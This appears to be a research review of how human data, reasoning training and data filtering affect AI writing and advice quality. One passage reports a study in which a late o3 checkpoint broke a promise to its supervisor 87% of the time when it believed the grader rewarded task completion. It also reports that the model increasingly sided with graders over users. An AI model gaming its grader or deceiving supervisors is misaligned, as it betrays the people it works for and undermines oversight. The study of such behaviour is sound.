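The health result relied on more human input than the story result. The researchers built their 13 health criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the model trained on a summary of the criteria used to test it. The result is good evidence that a short list of expert priorities can help a lot, but not that health advice can improve without experts.

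The story result has a different limit. Training raised the 4B model's win rate from 12.1% to 40.0% against the untrained 8B model and from 1.8% to 27.9% against the untrained 14B model, so it still lost most comparisons with both. Catching up with larger models is useful for a small model, but a company training its largest model has no larger one to catch up with. Still, the benefit did not shrink with size in the range tested. The trained models' win rate against their own starting points rose from 54.6% at 0.6B parameters to 75.2% at 14B.

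### Rewards without labels or outside judges

In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned writing into a game with a checkable answer. The model plays all five players, who receive the same story prompt, except that 20% of the text is masked for one player, the spy. Each player writes a story, then reads the stories and votes on which one the spy wrote. The program has a record of who the spy is, so it can reward correct votes automatically.

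The writers' reward depends on the votes they attract. For the spy it is

reward = −β · (votes for the spy − average votes for each other player)

where β sets the strength of the reward. The other four share the opposite amount, and any of them who attracts more votes than the rest loses some of it. A player with the full prompt should therefore make good use of it, while the spy should hide the gap.

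Only the voting is verifiable. The voters look for the weakest story using criteria written for the task, so they act as AI judges for the writers, and a dull story can attract votes even if its writer had the whole prompt. The votes tracked quality to some extent. Across 100 games, GPT-4o tended to rank stories with more votes lower.

Ten doctoral students ranked stories for 400 prompts and placed the trained Qwen3-4B above the original 80% of the time on one writing test and 85% on another. GPT-4o judged the trained model about equal to one trained with GPT-4o judging by a rubric, preferring it in 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons. The rubric training cost about $900 in judging fees, which the game avoided.

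Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, ignored the final answer and rewarded the shape of the thinking trace. Their program splits a trace into steps and groups similar ones, so that calculations might form one group and checks another. It links two groups whenever the trace moves directly between them. The reward is

reward = ½ · C + 1 / (1 + L)

C measures how often two groups linked to the same third group are also linked to each other. L is the average number of links on the shortest route between two groups. If a trace moves from planning to calculating to checking and back to planning, the three groups form a triangle, so C and L are both 1 and the reward is at its maximum of 1. If it passes through four groups one after another without returning to any of them, C is 0, L is 1.67 and the reward is 0.375.

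The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 3,294 open-ended prompts without answers or ratings. Its score on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, rose from 29.9 to 40.3. DPO on existing preference labels raised it only to 30.3. The structural reward helped most with code (up 15.3 points) and mathematics (up 11.4), and less with creative writing (up 6.0) and with information and advice (up 4.8).

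The overall gain was 10.4 points with GPT-4o as the judge, 4.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.4 with Claude Sonnet 5, though each judge uses the scale differently. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate rose from 24.0% to 30.4%. No human readers compared the answers.

### Better reasoning, old abilities or a pleased judge

The spy game gives some evidence against better reasoning as the general explanation. Wang, Shi and colleagues also ran a mathematics version, in which the players write and solve problems. Training on it raised Qwen3-4B's MATH500 score from 68.2 to 79.5 but made its stories worse, and GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's only 40.9% of the time. Training on summarising improved the stories, which won 59.1% of the same comparisons, and training on stories slightly improved summarising.

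This fits the suspicion that mathematics training helped Yin's base models mainly by teaching them to answer at all. Qwen3-4B was already an assistant, so it could not improve in that way.

SARL's result is more favourable to the reasoning account, because its reward depends only on the trace. The trace's structure also seems to be related to good reasoning. The researchers sampled 256 answers from the untrained model to each of 30 competition problems. A randomly chosen answer was correct about 23% of the time, while the answer with the best-structured trace was correct 50% of the time. This was the highest possible score, because the model had found a correct answer to only half the problems.

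Another possible explanation is that well-structured traces are more likely to finish. The untrained model's responses to these competition problems averaged 7,728 tokens, close to the 8,192-token limit in training, and a response cut off at the limit is likely to be both badly structured and wrong. On WildBench, training shortened the average response from 2,678 to 2,303 tokens, so the model may partly have learned to reach its answer before the limit.

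Training on self-judged stories probably brought out abilities the model already had. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model, and the only new information about good stories was a list of criteria. The rest of its sense of what makes a story good had to come from earlier training, and so largely from human prose and ratings. The gains needed almost no new human input, which counts against the view that more human data drives progress, but they should stop once the model writes as well as it can judge.

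Human readers' judgements make it unlikely that the story results come only from tricks that work on AI judges. SARL has no such check. The risk of such tricks also grows with the amount of reinforcement learning, according to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and another swapped their preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

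A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader therefore shifted the late version's behaviour by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the earlier one. During training, the model also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader over users or developers across 14 coding tests with harmless differences of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

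These tests covered coding and honesty. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may think about graders on tasks that resemble its training but rely on what satisfies users in ordinary chat. If a model did learn to write stories by working out what any judge would reward, checking them with a second judge would be less reassuring, because the stories might please that judge for the same reason.

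### Fine-tuning on an author's books

Training on more human prose can achieve what prompting does not. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate well-known authors. Each writer received 20 excerpts from an author, notes on the author's style and a scene description, and wrote up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions.

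The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained each copy to write the excerpts from the descriptions. They left the passages that the writers had imitated out of the training data.

The same 28 writers served as the expert readers, but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people. Neither group knew which excerpts came from a model. The table shows how often readers chose the model's excerpt over the human writer's. The figures for prompted models were calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

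| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Fine-tuning on books reversed the experts' preference. General readers had already preferred the prompted models' writing, so whether the extra prose was needed depends on the intended readers.

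The prompted and fine-tuned excerpts differed in ways other than fine-tuning. The prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and covered 30. The researchers had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned excerpts, and generated new ones when details were missing. These differences could explain some of the improvement, but probably not a swing of 31 percentage points among experts. The human writers were also imitating someone else, so the study does not show that the model would beat them when they write in their own voice.

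Fine-tuning used a modest amount of prose. It cost $25 per million tokens, and the median total was $81 per author, including $3 to generate 100,000 words. That implies about 3 million training tokens for the median author, with a range from about 0.9 million to 11 million. Most models trained on their author's books three times, so the amount of distinct text may have been smaller.

The researchers had 22 books by Haruki Murakami and only two by Tony Tulathimutte, but across authors the improvement from fine-tuning had almost no correlation with the amount of text. If fine-tuning had mainly taught GPT-4o new skills, more text should have helped more. The pretraining data probably included many of these authors' books. Fine-tuning may have worked largely by removing habits the model acquired in training after pretraining, which would explain why so little text was enough. An AI detector flagged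 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés accounted for part of the experts' dislike of detectable text before fine-tuning but not afterwards.

The study supports the data account in one respect, because human prose produced an improvement that good instructions and 20 examples did not. But the prose came from books anyone could buy, and a small amount was enough.

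### Learning a reward from expert writing

Fine-tuning trains a model to copy expert prose, whereas *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta and several universities, uses that prose to improve the AI judges that score writing. The researchers removed one section from good computer science papers and had Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol write a replacement. AI judges preferred the models' sections to the human originals in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons. With a standard rubric written by a model, the models' sections scored higher every time. If the originals are better, training against such judges makes a model's writing worse.

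The remedy is to revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the rubrics score human sections above the model's. An optimising model is given the current instructions, the gap between human and model scores, and the cases where the rubric ranked the sections in the wrong order, and it proposes a revision. The researchers used only 52 human sections, from 13 papers. On five held-out papers, the model's sections went from scoring 4.2 points above the human ones to scoring 2.8 points below them.

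The early rubrics rewarded coverage, which encouraged the model to cram a summary of the whole paper into each section. The revised rubrics rewarded concision and careful selection. The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 section-writing tasks from 561 papers. After each round, they learned new rubrics to target the remaining weaknesses.

In a blind test on the team's own papers, its members preferred the trained model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2. This result is unlikely to be luck, but these readers had designed the training and may have recognised the qualities it rewarded. The method also assumes that human and model writing differ only in quality. A rubric could instead pick up harmless human habits, though the optimising model was instructed to avoid "superficial tells".

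The failure of the ordinary judges suggests a limit on how much models can improve by training on their own judgements. Qwen3-4B could tell a weak story from a better one well enough to improve its own writing. But a judge that rates a model's prose above an expert's cannot train a model to write like the expert. The 52 sections helped because they corrected this error in the judge's ratings.

### Rewarding closeness to a reference answer

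A developer with good answers to imitate can also reward a model for coming close to them without copying every word. Jiang and colleagues' main method does this with simple programs. A model first lists the key points of a reference answer and the short keywords that express them, which make up about 15% of the text. During training, a program checks whether a new answer contains these keywords in the same order:

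content score for a key point = (longest sequence of keywords in the same order in both answers) / (number of keywords in whichever answer has more)

If the reference contains "mortgage", "savings" and "evening course" in that order, and the new answer contains "savings", "mortgage" and "evening course", the score is 2/3. When the researchers instead counted keywords regardless of order, the 3B base model's open-ended average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, because the model learned to pad its answers with keywords. Other short programs compare length and formatting.

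With 10,000 prompts, this method beat fine-tuning on 100,000 example answers, by 31.1 to 30.5 for the 3B base model and 39.8 to 38.5 for the 7B one. The real difference in data is somewhat less than tenfold, because each of the 10,000 prompts came with three references. With only one reference per prompt, the 3B model still scored 30.7.

GPT-4o-mini, not people, wrote all of these references, and it also extracted the keywords and wrote the checking programs. When Llama3-70B did all of this instead, the score fell to 28.9, a bigger loss than going from three references to one. Better references might therefore help more than additional ones. Expert human answers are the obvious next thing to try, but this experiment does not show how much they would add.

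### Gain for the human material used

These studies measured different things with different judges, so their results cannot be combined into a single figure for gain per page of human writing. Even so, the studies used surprisingly little human material.

| Training | Human material added for the task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Stories judged by the model itself | 13 criteria | People preferred them to the original model's 70.5% of the time |
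| Stories from the spy game | Existing prompts and written voting criteria | People preferred them to the original model's 80–85% of the time |
| Reward for the structure of thinking | 3,294 existing prompts | Up 4.4 to 10.4 points on WildBench, depending on the judge |
| Fine-tuning on an author's books | About 0.9 to 11 million tokens per author | Experts chose the model over human writers 58% of the time, up from 27% with prompting |
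| Rubrics learned from expert writing | 52 sections for the rubrics, 561 papers for the tasks | The researchers preferred the trained model by 16 to 2 |
| Closeness to reference answers | 10,000 prompts, with references written by a model | Open-ended average up from 9.6 to 31.1 |

Different people judged different stories, so the spy game's larger win rate does not show that written criteria are useless. Comparisons within a single study are safer. In Jiang's study, the first 10,000 example answers raised the 3B base model's average by 17.1 points. The next 90,000 added 3.8 points, so each later example added, on average, about a fortieth as much as an early one. Using the first 10,000 prompts with a better reward added more than those 90,000 examples did.

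Diminishing returns this steep count against a simple version of the data account, in which quality rises with the number of examples, but are compatible with one in which a small amount of the right material matters a great deal. The 10,000 early examples taught a base model to behave like an assistant, and later examples of the same kind added less. The 52 expert sections instead corrected what the judges valued.

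Which material helped also depended on the researchers' standard of success. Researchers who used no expert prose showed that a small model could beat its own earlier version. The two projects that measured their models against expert writers both used expert prose, although those experts had already published it.

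## Data against model design in pretraining progress

Pretraining uses far more human prose than the later stages, so it is a natural place to look for new human input. Several people argue that most pretraining progress comes from better data rather than better model design. Whether this supports the data account depends on how the data got better. A company can add human writing that its earlier models never trained on, more carefully filter the writing it already had, or add synthetic data. Only the first counts as new human input.

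### Old models on new data, new models on old data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared how much data and model design contributed to pretraining progress between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a public collection of training text and an openly published model recipe, which covers the architecture, the learning algorithm and settings such as the learning rate. They trained small models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, using up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per run.

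Researchers usually measure pretraining by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text, because a model trained mostly on encyclopaedia articles will be good at predicting other encyclopaedia articles. Patel and Han therefore used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. OLMES scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starting points.

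They expressed each improvement as a saving in computing power. The newer data let a model reach the same score with 12.0 times less computing power, and the newer model recipes with 3.7 times less. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Simply adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so new data did not need a new recipe to be useful. If the savings multiply, together they come to about 44 times, and data's share on a logarithmic scale is

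ln 12.0 / (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) ≈ 66%

The 2019 text was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on scrapes of the whole web and keeps pages that a trained classifier predicts will improve a model's performance.

The greater size of the newer collections probably explains little of the gain. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a model with 290 million parameters on about 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText holds more than that, so the gain presumably came mostly from which pages the models were trained on.

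Some of those pages were new to training, since the early collection included only pages that Reddit users had recommended. But nobody wrote them for a language model, and most of the collections are subsets of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Patel and Han did not test new sources, expert-written material or synthetic data, so their twelvefold saving is mainly evidence that better selection helps. Some of the saving may also come from selecting data that closely matches the test, if the filters' builders judged "performance" by short-answer questions like those in OLMES.

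### Why large models may differ

Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so junk text crowds out useful text. A large model can absorb more and may learn to separate the two by itself. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a model trained on dozens of passes through a small, excellent collection does worse than one trained on a larger, more ordinary collection. This shortage affects leading companies more, because they train some models on up to 100 times as much text as would make the best use of the training budget, in order to keep those models small enough to run cheaply.

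They also warn against concluding that model design was unimportant. As models grow, training tends to break down because the numbers that guide learning become extremely large or shrink to almost zero, or because the chips run out of memory. A design change that saves nothing in a small run may make a large run possible. The 3.7 figure cannot include this benefit, because the recipes in the experiment only had to work at a small scale.

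Beren Millidge, the best-known advocate of the view that data drives progress, also stresses this role of model design. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), he rejects the idea that architecture research is mostly a search for tweaks that lower the loss slightly. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) adds that many learning algorithms fail at scale, and that researchers could not scale models properly until they had Adam, variants of which most developers still use.

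### Millidge's thesis and its critics

Forecasters often divide AI progress into computing power and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever computing power does not explain. In 2025, Millidge argued that much of this remainder came from better data. He noted that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. He credited Qwen3's larger training set and, above all, its closer match to the abilities people test. He suggested testing this by training old and new designs on old and new data, and said he would bet heavily on the data. Patel and Han ran a similar experiment, and its small-scale results support his prediction.

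Millidge's thesis covers every kind of better data, though, not just human data. He attributes Qwen3's strength partly to vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He also cites the large sums that companies pay experts for questions and worked answers. If Qwen3's strength came mostly from the synthetic data, his thesis would be right, but the claim that human data drives progress would still be wrong.

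Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers synthetic data the strongest part of Millidge's case. Training a small model to imitate a larger one can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, though such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. But Ho is not convinced that synthetic data can account for the pace of progress, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' output still found extremely fast progress. However, he also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

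Patel and Han's result accounts for less than half of the progress that Ho is trying to explain. Their combined saving averages about 1.9 times a year over six years. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is around 10 times a year, although he would not be surprised by anything from 2 to 50.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried a similar accounting for nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy released. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but costs about $73 to train rather than $43,000. Byrnes suggested that this 600-fold saving might break down as follows:

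6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (faster software) × 8 (better data) = 600

He offers these factors only as a plausible story, but the ratio of 8 to 5 agrees in direction with Patel and Han's measurements. The better data was FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages that a program selected from the web, so this gain would also come from filtering.

One reader of Byrnes's post objected that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it, citing AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from games against itself. The reader added that data made for RLVR would be useless if nobody had invented RLVR. Both objections weaken the claim that data progress and algorithmic progress are separate. They matter less for the data account, because machine-written text doesn't support that account whether it is classed as data or as algorithmic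 progress.

### A few changes that grow with scale

Much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of inventions may come from scaling up a few old ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

One study started with a tiny version of the Transformer, the design that most language models use, with 3.6 million parameters. It swapped individual components for older alternatives and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same loss. The model needed 1.17 times as much with an older activation function, 1.44 times as much with an older way of encoding word order, and 1.67 times as much with an older learning algorithm. The largest increase, 1.87 times, came from reverting to the older choice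 of where the model rescales its internal values. Changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

Multiplying such gains together overstates their combined effect. Multiplying them by the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer gives an expected saving of 21.7 times, but the measured saving was 7.9 times. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T.

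They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

C is computing power, A is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster and its advantage grows as computing power increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

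The curves imply a 352-fold saving in computing power when extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, which changed how developers divide computing power between model size and training text, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. These factors multiply to a total saving of about 3,360 times, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The Chinchilla correction counts as algorithmic, but it works by training a model of a given size on more text.

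This is a very long extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the tested range. The claim that scale-dependent changes dominate is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

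Critics of Byrnes's post also complained that the paper leaves out many innovations, such as Muon, a newer learning algorithm that one critic estimated gives about a twofold gain. One of the paper's authors replied that most of these innovations came after 2023, when the study ends.

### Why loss does not settle the question about data

Gundlach and colleagues' total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. In an earlier version of the paper, the gap was only about 3. One reader of Millidge's essay noted that this gap does not cap what data could have contributed in 11 years, as a naive reading would suggest, because both the paper and the estimate it tries to explain use loss, while better data is especially likely to improve performance on actual tasks.

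Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not measure the benefit of better data. The 22,000 figure could also leave out much of that benefit, because a model scores well on a fixed sample of web text by predicting whatever the sample contains, including spam and badly extracted pages. Millidge guesses that Llama 2 still contains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. On a sample full of such posts, Qwen3 might score worse than Llama 2 despite its more useful training data.

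Fogelson, a coauthor, replied to readers that the paper does not claim that data must fill the remaining gap, and certainly not that data explains improvements in capability more broadly. Fogelson also rejected the conclusion that better data had made all the difference. In Fogelson's view, many specific changes have led to many specific differences in what models can do, and these are hard to measure in the same units.

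For data, the paper relies on others' estimates. It cites *DataComp-LM* (2024), which claimed a tenfold saving for its best collection of web text, although most older collections were within a factor of three of one another. The DataComp-LM runs used between 10 and 1,000 times as much computing power as Patel and Han's largest run. Good data selection thus seems to help well beyond the smallest models, though these runs were still far smaller than those used to train the leading models.

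### Recent loss figures from the leading companies

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the pretraining loss of the company's successive models since GPT-3.5. Such data on large models is rarely public. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

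These figures do not show whether better data caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated over that time all at once. In that case, data, model design and computing power may all have improved together. OpenAI also measured the loss on code from its own codebase, so the figures may not apply to writing such as short stories.

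Lower pretraining loss also accounts for only part of recent progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

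Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much open reasoning models improve when the loss of their base models stays the same. At fixed loss, their score on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Measuring the loss on code, web text or other pretraining data gave similar results. About half of recent progress in these models may therefore come from something other than better text prediction, such as RLVR, new human examples, or pretraining data that teaches useful skills without lowering the loss.

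### Which improvements used new human writing

The known improvements in data fall mostly into filtering and synthetic data:

| Improvement | Kind of better data | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice of web pages, 2019 to 2025 | Mostly filtering, with some newly scraped human writing | 12 times less computing power in small models |
| Educational pages for nanochat | Filtering | About 8 times less, on Byrnes's guess |
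| *DataComp-LM*'s best collection | Filtering | 10 times less |
| Training on a larger model's output, as with DistilBERT | Synthetic | 97% of the capabilities for 3% of the training cost |
| Artificial mathematics, code and quiz questions in Qwen3 | Synthetic | Not measured separately |
| Rephrased knowledge and mathematics texts in Moonshot's Kimi K2 | Synthetic, based on human originals | Better than simply repeating the originals |
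| Many more books in DeepMind's Gopher | New human writing | Possibly part of a tenfold saving |
| Questions and worked answers from paid experts | New human writing | No public measurement |

Rephrasing is a borderline case, because a model rewords content that people wrote. If a model rewrites one solicitor's explanation of inheritance law in ten ways, a later model may learn the explanation better, even though no person has added anything to it.

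The best case for new human writing is Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. One of Byrnes's critics showed that it matched two models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of picking the likeliest continuation of a short passage, with roughly a tenth of their computing power. The critic took this as evidence for better methods, since none of the models had learned from a larger model or from paid experts. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection had far more news and about 20 times as much book text, 2.1 terabytes compared with about 0.1. If the books made the difference, adding good human prose to pretraining helped as much as years of better filtering. But DeepMind may have trained its model more skilfully, and nobody has tested this by training Gopher without the extra books.

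Filtering looks best in the table partly because it is the easiest to study. Anyone can download Common Crawl and try a new filter, but companies keep their scanned books and expert answers private. The lack of measured gains from new human writing is therefore only weak evidence that those gains are small. Without such measurements, however, Patel and Han's twelvefold saving cannot be counted as support for the data account. People can also pay for new writing to use after pretraining, when a small amount seems to have a large effect.

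### What this means for stories and advice

None of these studies tested models on writing stories or giving career advice. OLMES is mostly multiple choice, HellaSwag has one right ending for each passage, and loss measures only how well a model predicts text. A model could improve on any of these measures without writing better stories.

Filtering for such tests could even make a model's stories worse. A classifier that selects pages useful for answering exam questions might throw out amateur fiction and forum threads in which people explain why they quit their jobs and what happened next. A model could learn a lot about giving career advice from these messy threads. But good advice also needs facts, and a model trained on better explanations of pensions or employment law may give better answers about them.

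These results also complicate the simple equation introduced earlier, which used model size to represent pretraining. Better data made Patel and Han's models much more capable without any more computing power. So when a new model writes better stories than an older one of the same size, better filtering may be a cause, along with reasoning and new human input.

A developer could separate these causes by giving one model previously unused fiction, another better-chosen web text and a third machine-rephrased text, in equal amounts and with everything else the same, including later training. Readers would then compare the models' stories. The experiment would need much larger pretraining runs than Patel and Han's, because models with a few hundred million parameters write so poorly that differences between their stories might mean little. Few outside the AI companies can afford such runs.

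## What successive released models show

Experiments on small models can hold almost everything fixed, but those models have had little reasoning training by commercial standards. Released models have had far more, and many more people have judged their answers, but a company rarely changes only one thing between releases. A few pairs of models are similar enough to serve as natural experiments, as long as one keeps track of what else differed.

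### o1-preview and GPT-4.5

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model with heavy reasoning training. A 2025 Epoch AI analysis of such models treats GPT-4o as o1-preview's likely predecessor. Epoch AI also estimates that the reasoning models it studied took less than 20% more computing power to train than their ordinary counterparts. Comparing the two models therefore shows roughly what reasoning training did to a model whose size stayed the same.

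OpenAI showed people pairs of answers to difficult, open-ended requests without telling them which model wrote each answer. The raters preferred o1-preview's answers by a large margin in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but the improvement was minimal in personal writing and text editing.

This result counts against the view that better reasoning alone makes letters and stories much better, since the effect should have appeared here. But a short personal letter may leave little for reasoning to improve. Outsiders also don't know how much training in writing o1-preview had. If it had less than GPT-4o, better reasoning may have made up for the difference.

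In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, without the kind of reasoning training that produced o1. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred it to GPT-4o on about 57% of everyday requests, 63% of professional ones and 57% of those meant to test creativity. Nine months later, it was still among the top five models on Chatbot Arena, although OpenAI had stopped offering it to developers, presumably because it cost so much to run.

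Reasoning training improved mathematics scores far more than size did. On the 2024 AIME competition, GPT-4o scored 9.3%. GPT-4.5, a huge model without reasoning training, scored 36.7%, while o3-mini, a small model with reasoning training, scored 87.3%. GPT-4.5 still remained popular with voters for most of a year.

This suggests that general writing quality depends heavily on what a model learns in pretraining. It is weaker evidence that human prose in particular caused the improvement, because a larger model also retains more facts, and GPT-4.5's AIME score shows that it reasoned better than GPT-4o. The improvement in creative work was also not very large, since people still preferred GPT-4o's answer about 43% of the time.

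Reasoning seems to have improved health advice more than it improved personal writing. On HealthBench, GPT-4o scored 32% and o1 scored 42%. But GPT-4.1, a later model without reasoning training, scored 48%, so OpenAI had also found other ways to improve health advice. The reasoning model o3 then reached 60%. A model that lists possible causes before it answers will probably satisfy more of HealthBench's criteria, but a patient may not find the fuller answer more useful.

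### Many pairs of models

Epoch AI also compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models across all its benchmarks. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on roughly 10% of them and raised scores by more than five percentage points on most of the others.

The tests with almost no improvement included Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark, which asks for coherent and engaging fiction, and GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. A program can easily measure the distance between a guess and the true location, so verifiability cannot fully explain which tests improved. Epoch AI suggests that the models' handling of images may have held them back, and that companies probably put less effort into GeoBench than into mathematics.

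Reasoning may also help some creative tasks more than others. AidanBench tests creative answers to open-ended questions, and o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all beat GPT-4.5 on it, despite GPT-4.5's reputation as a good writer. A model that reasons before answering can come up with many ideas and discard the repetitive ones, but this may do much less to improve how its sentences sound.

To put gains on different tests on a common scale, Epoch AI asks how much more pretraining would have produced the same improvement. It first fits an S-shaped curve that relates a test score to the computing power used in pretraining. It then finds the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score:

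log₁₀(equivalent gain) = (log-odds of reasoning model's score − log-odds of ordinary model's score) / b

Here b is how much the log-odds rise when pretraining computing power increases tenfold. On a test of hard science questions, reasoning training improved o1's results about as much as a ninefold increase in pretraining would have. This multiple, the equivalent gain, is one for a task that gains nothing from reasoning training. For the few mathematics and science tests with enough data, the estimates centre on about ten, and those for the Claude models range from one to a hundred.

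This scale can mislead when applied to stories. If larger models write only slightly better stories, b is small, and even a tiny improvement from reasoning will look equivalent to a huge amount of pretraining. The modest preference for GPT-4.5's creative answers suggests that b may be small for writing.

Epoch AI warns that most benchmarks use closed questions with easily checked answers, which are the questions on which reasoning models do best. Improvement on nine in ten benchmarks therefore does not mean that models improved on the same share of real tasks.

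### Turning thinking on and off

Some models can answer with or without a thinking trace. Comparing the two modes avoids most of the problems of comparing different models, because size, knowledge and training are identical. But this comparison measures only the value of thinking before a particular answer. If reasoning training has also improved the model's direct answers, the comparison misses that gain because both modes share it.

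Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI assumes that reasoning training was the main upgrade. On that assumption, the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off measures the effect of the training, and turning thinking on accounts for the rest of the gain. The two contributed about equally on the mathematics and science tests, so comparing only the two modes of 3.7 would miss about half the total gain.

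Claude 3.7 Sonnet may reason in its answers even with thinking off, which blurs the split between the two modes. With thinking off, it produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning thinking on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

Epoch AI's split covers only checkable questions. For open-ended answers, the best evidence on thinking is still Bhaskar and colleagues' controlled comparison, in which thinking improved chat moderately and creative writing only a little.

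Newer reasoning models are also harder to use as natural experiments, because their extra training may no longer be mostly mathematics and code. In 2025, OpenAI developed general techniques for improving models on hard-to-verify tasks as part of its work on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Once a company also uses reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, a reasoning model could write better stories because it was trained directly on stories.

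### Open-ended work in 2026

Models have since improved at a wide range of open-ended work. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) collected every example he could find and concluded that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. He thinks research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but probably still fast.

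In creative writing, his main evidence is Text Arena, where people rate different models' writing side by side and the best models have improved steadily. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers also preferred AI-written text to passages by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. The quiz is less clear evidence of recent progress, since general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' 2025 study already preferred prompted models to trained writers.

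Book sales show that many people will pay for AI-assisted writing. Todd reports that about 20% of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these earned about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. If both figures cover the same set of books, AI-assisted books earned on average about 44% as much as other books. But sales also depend on price, subject and marketing, and cheaper production would increase the number of AI-assisted books even if the models' writing had stopped improving.

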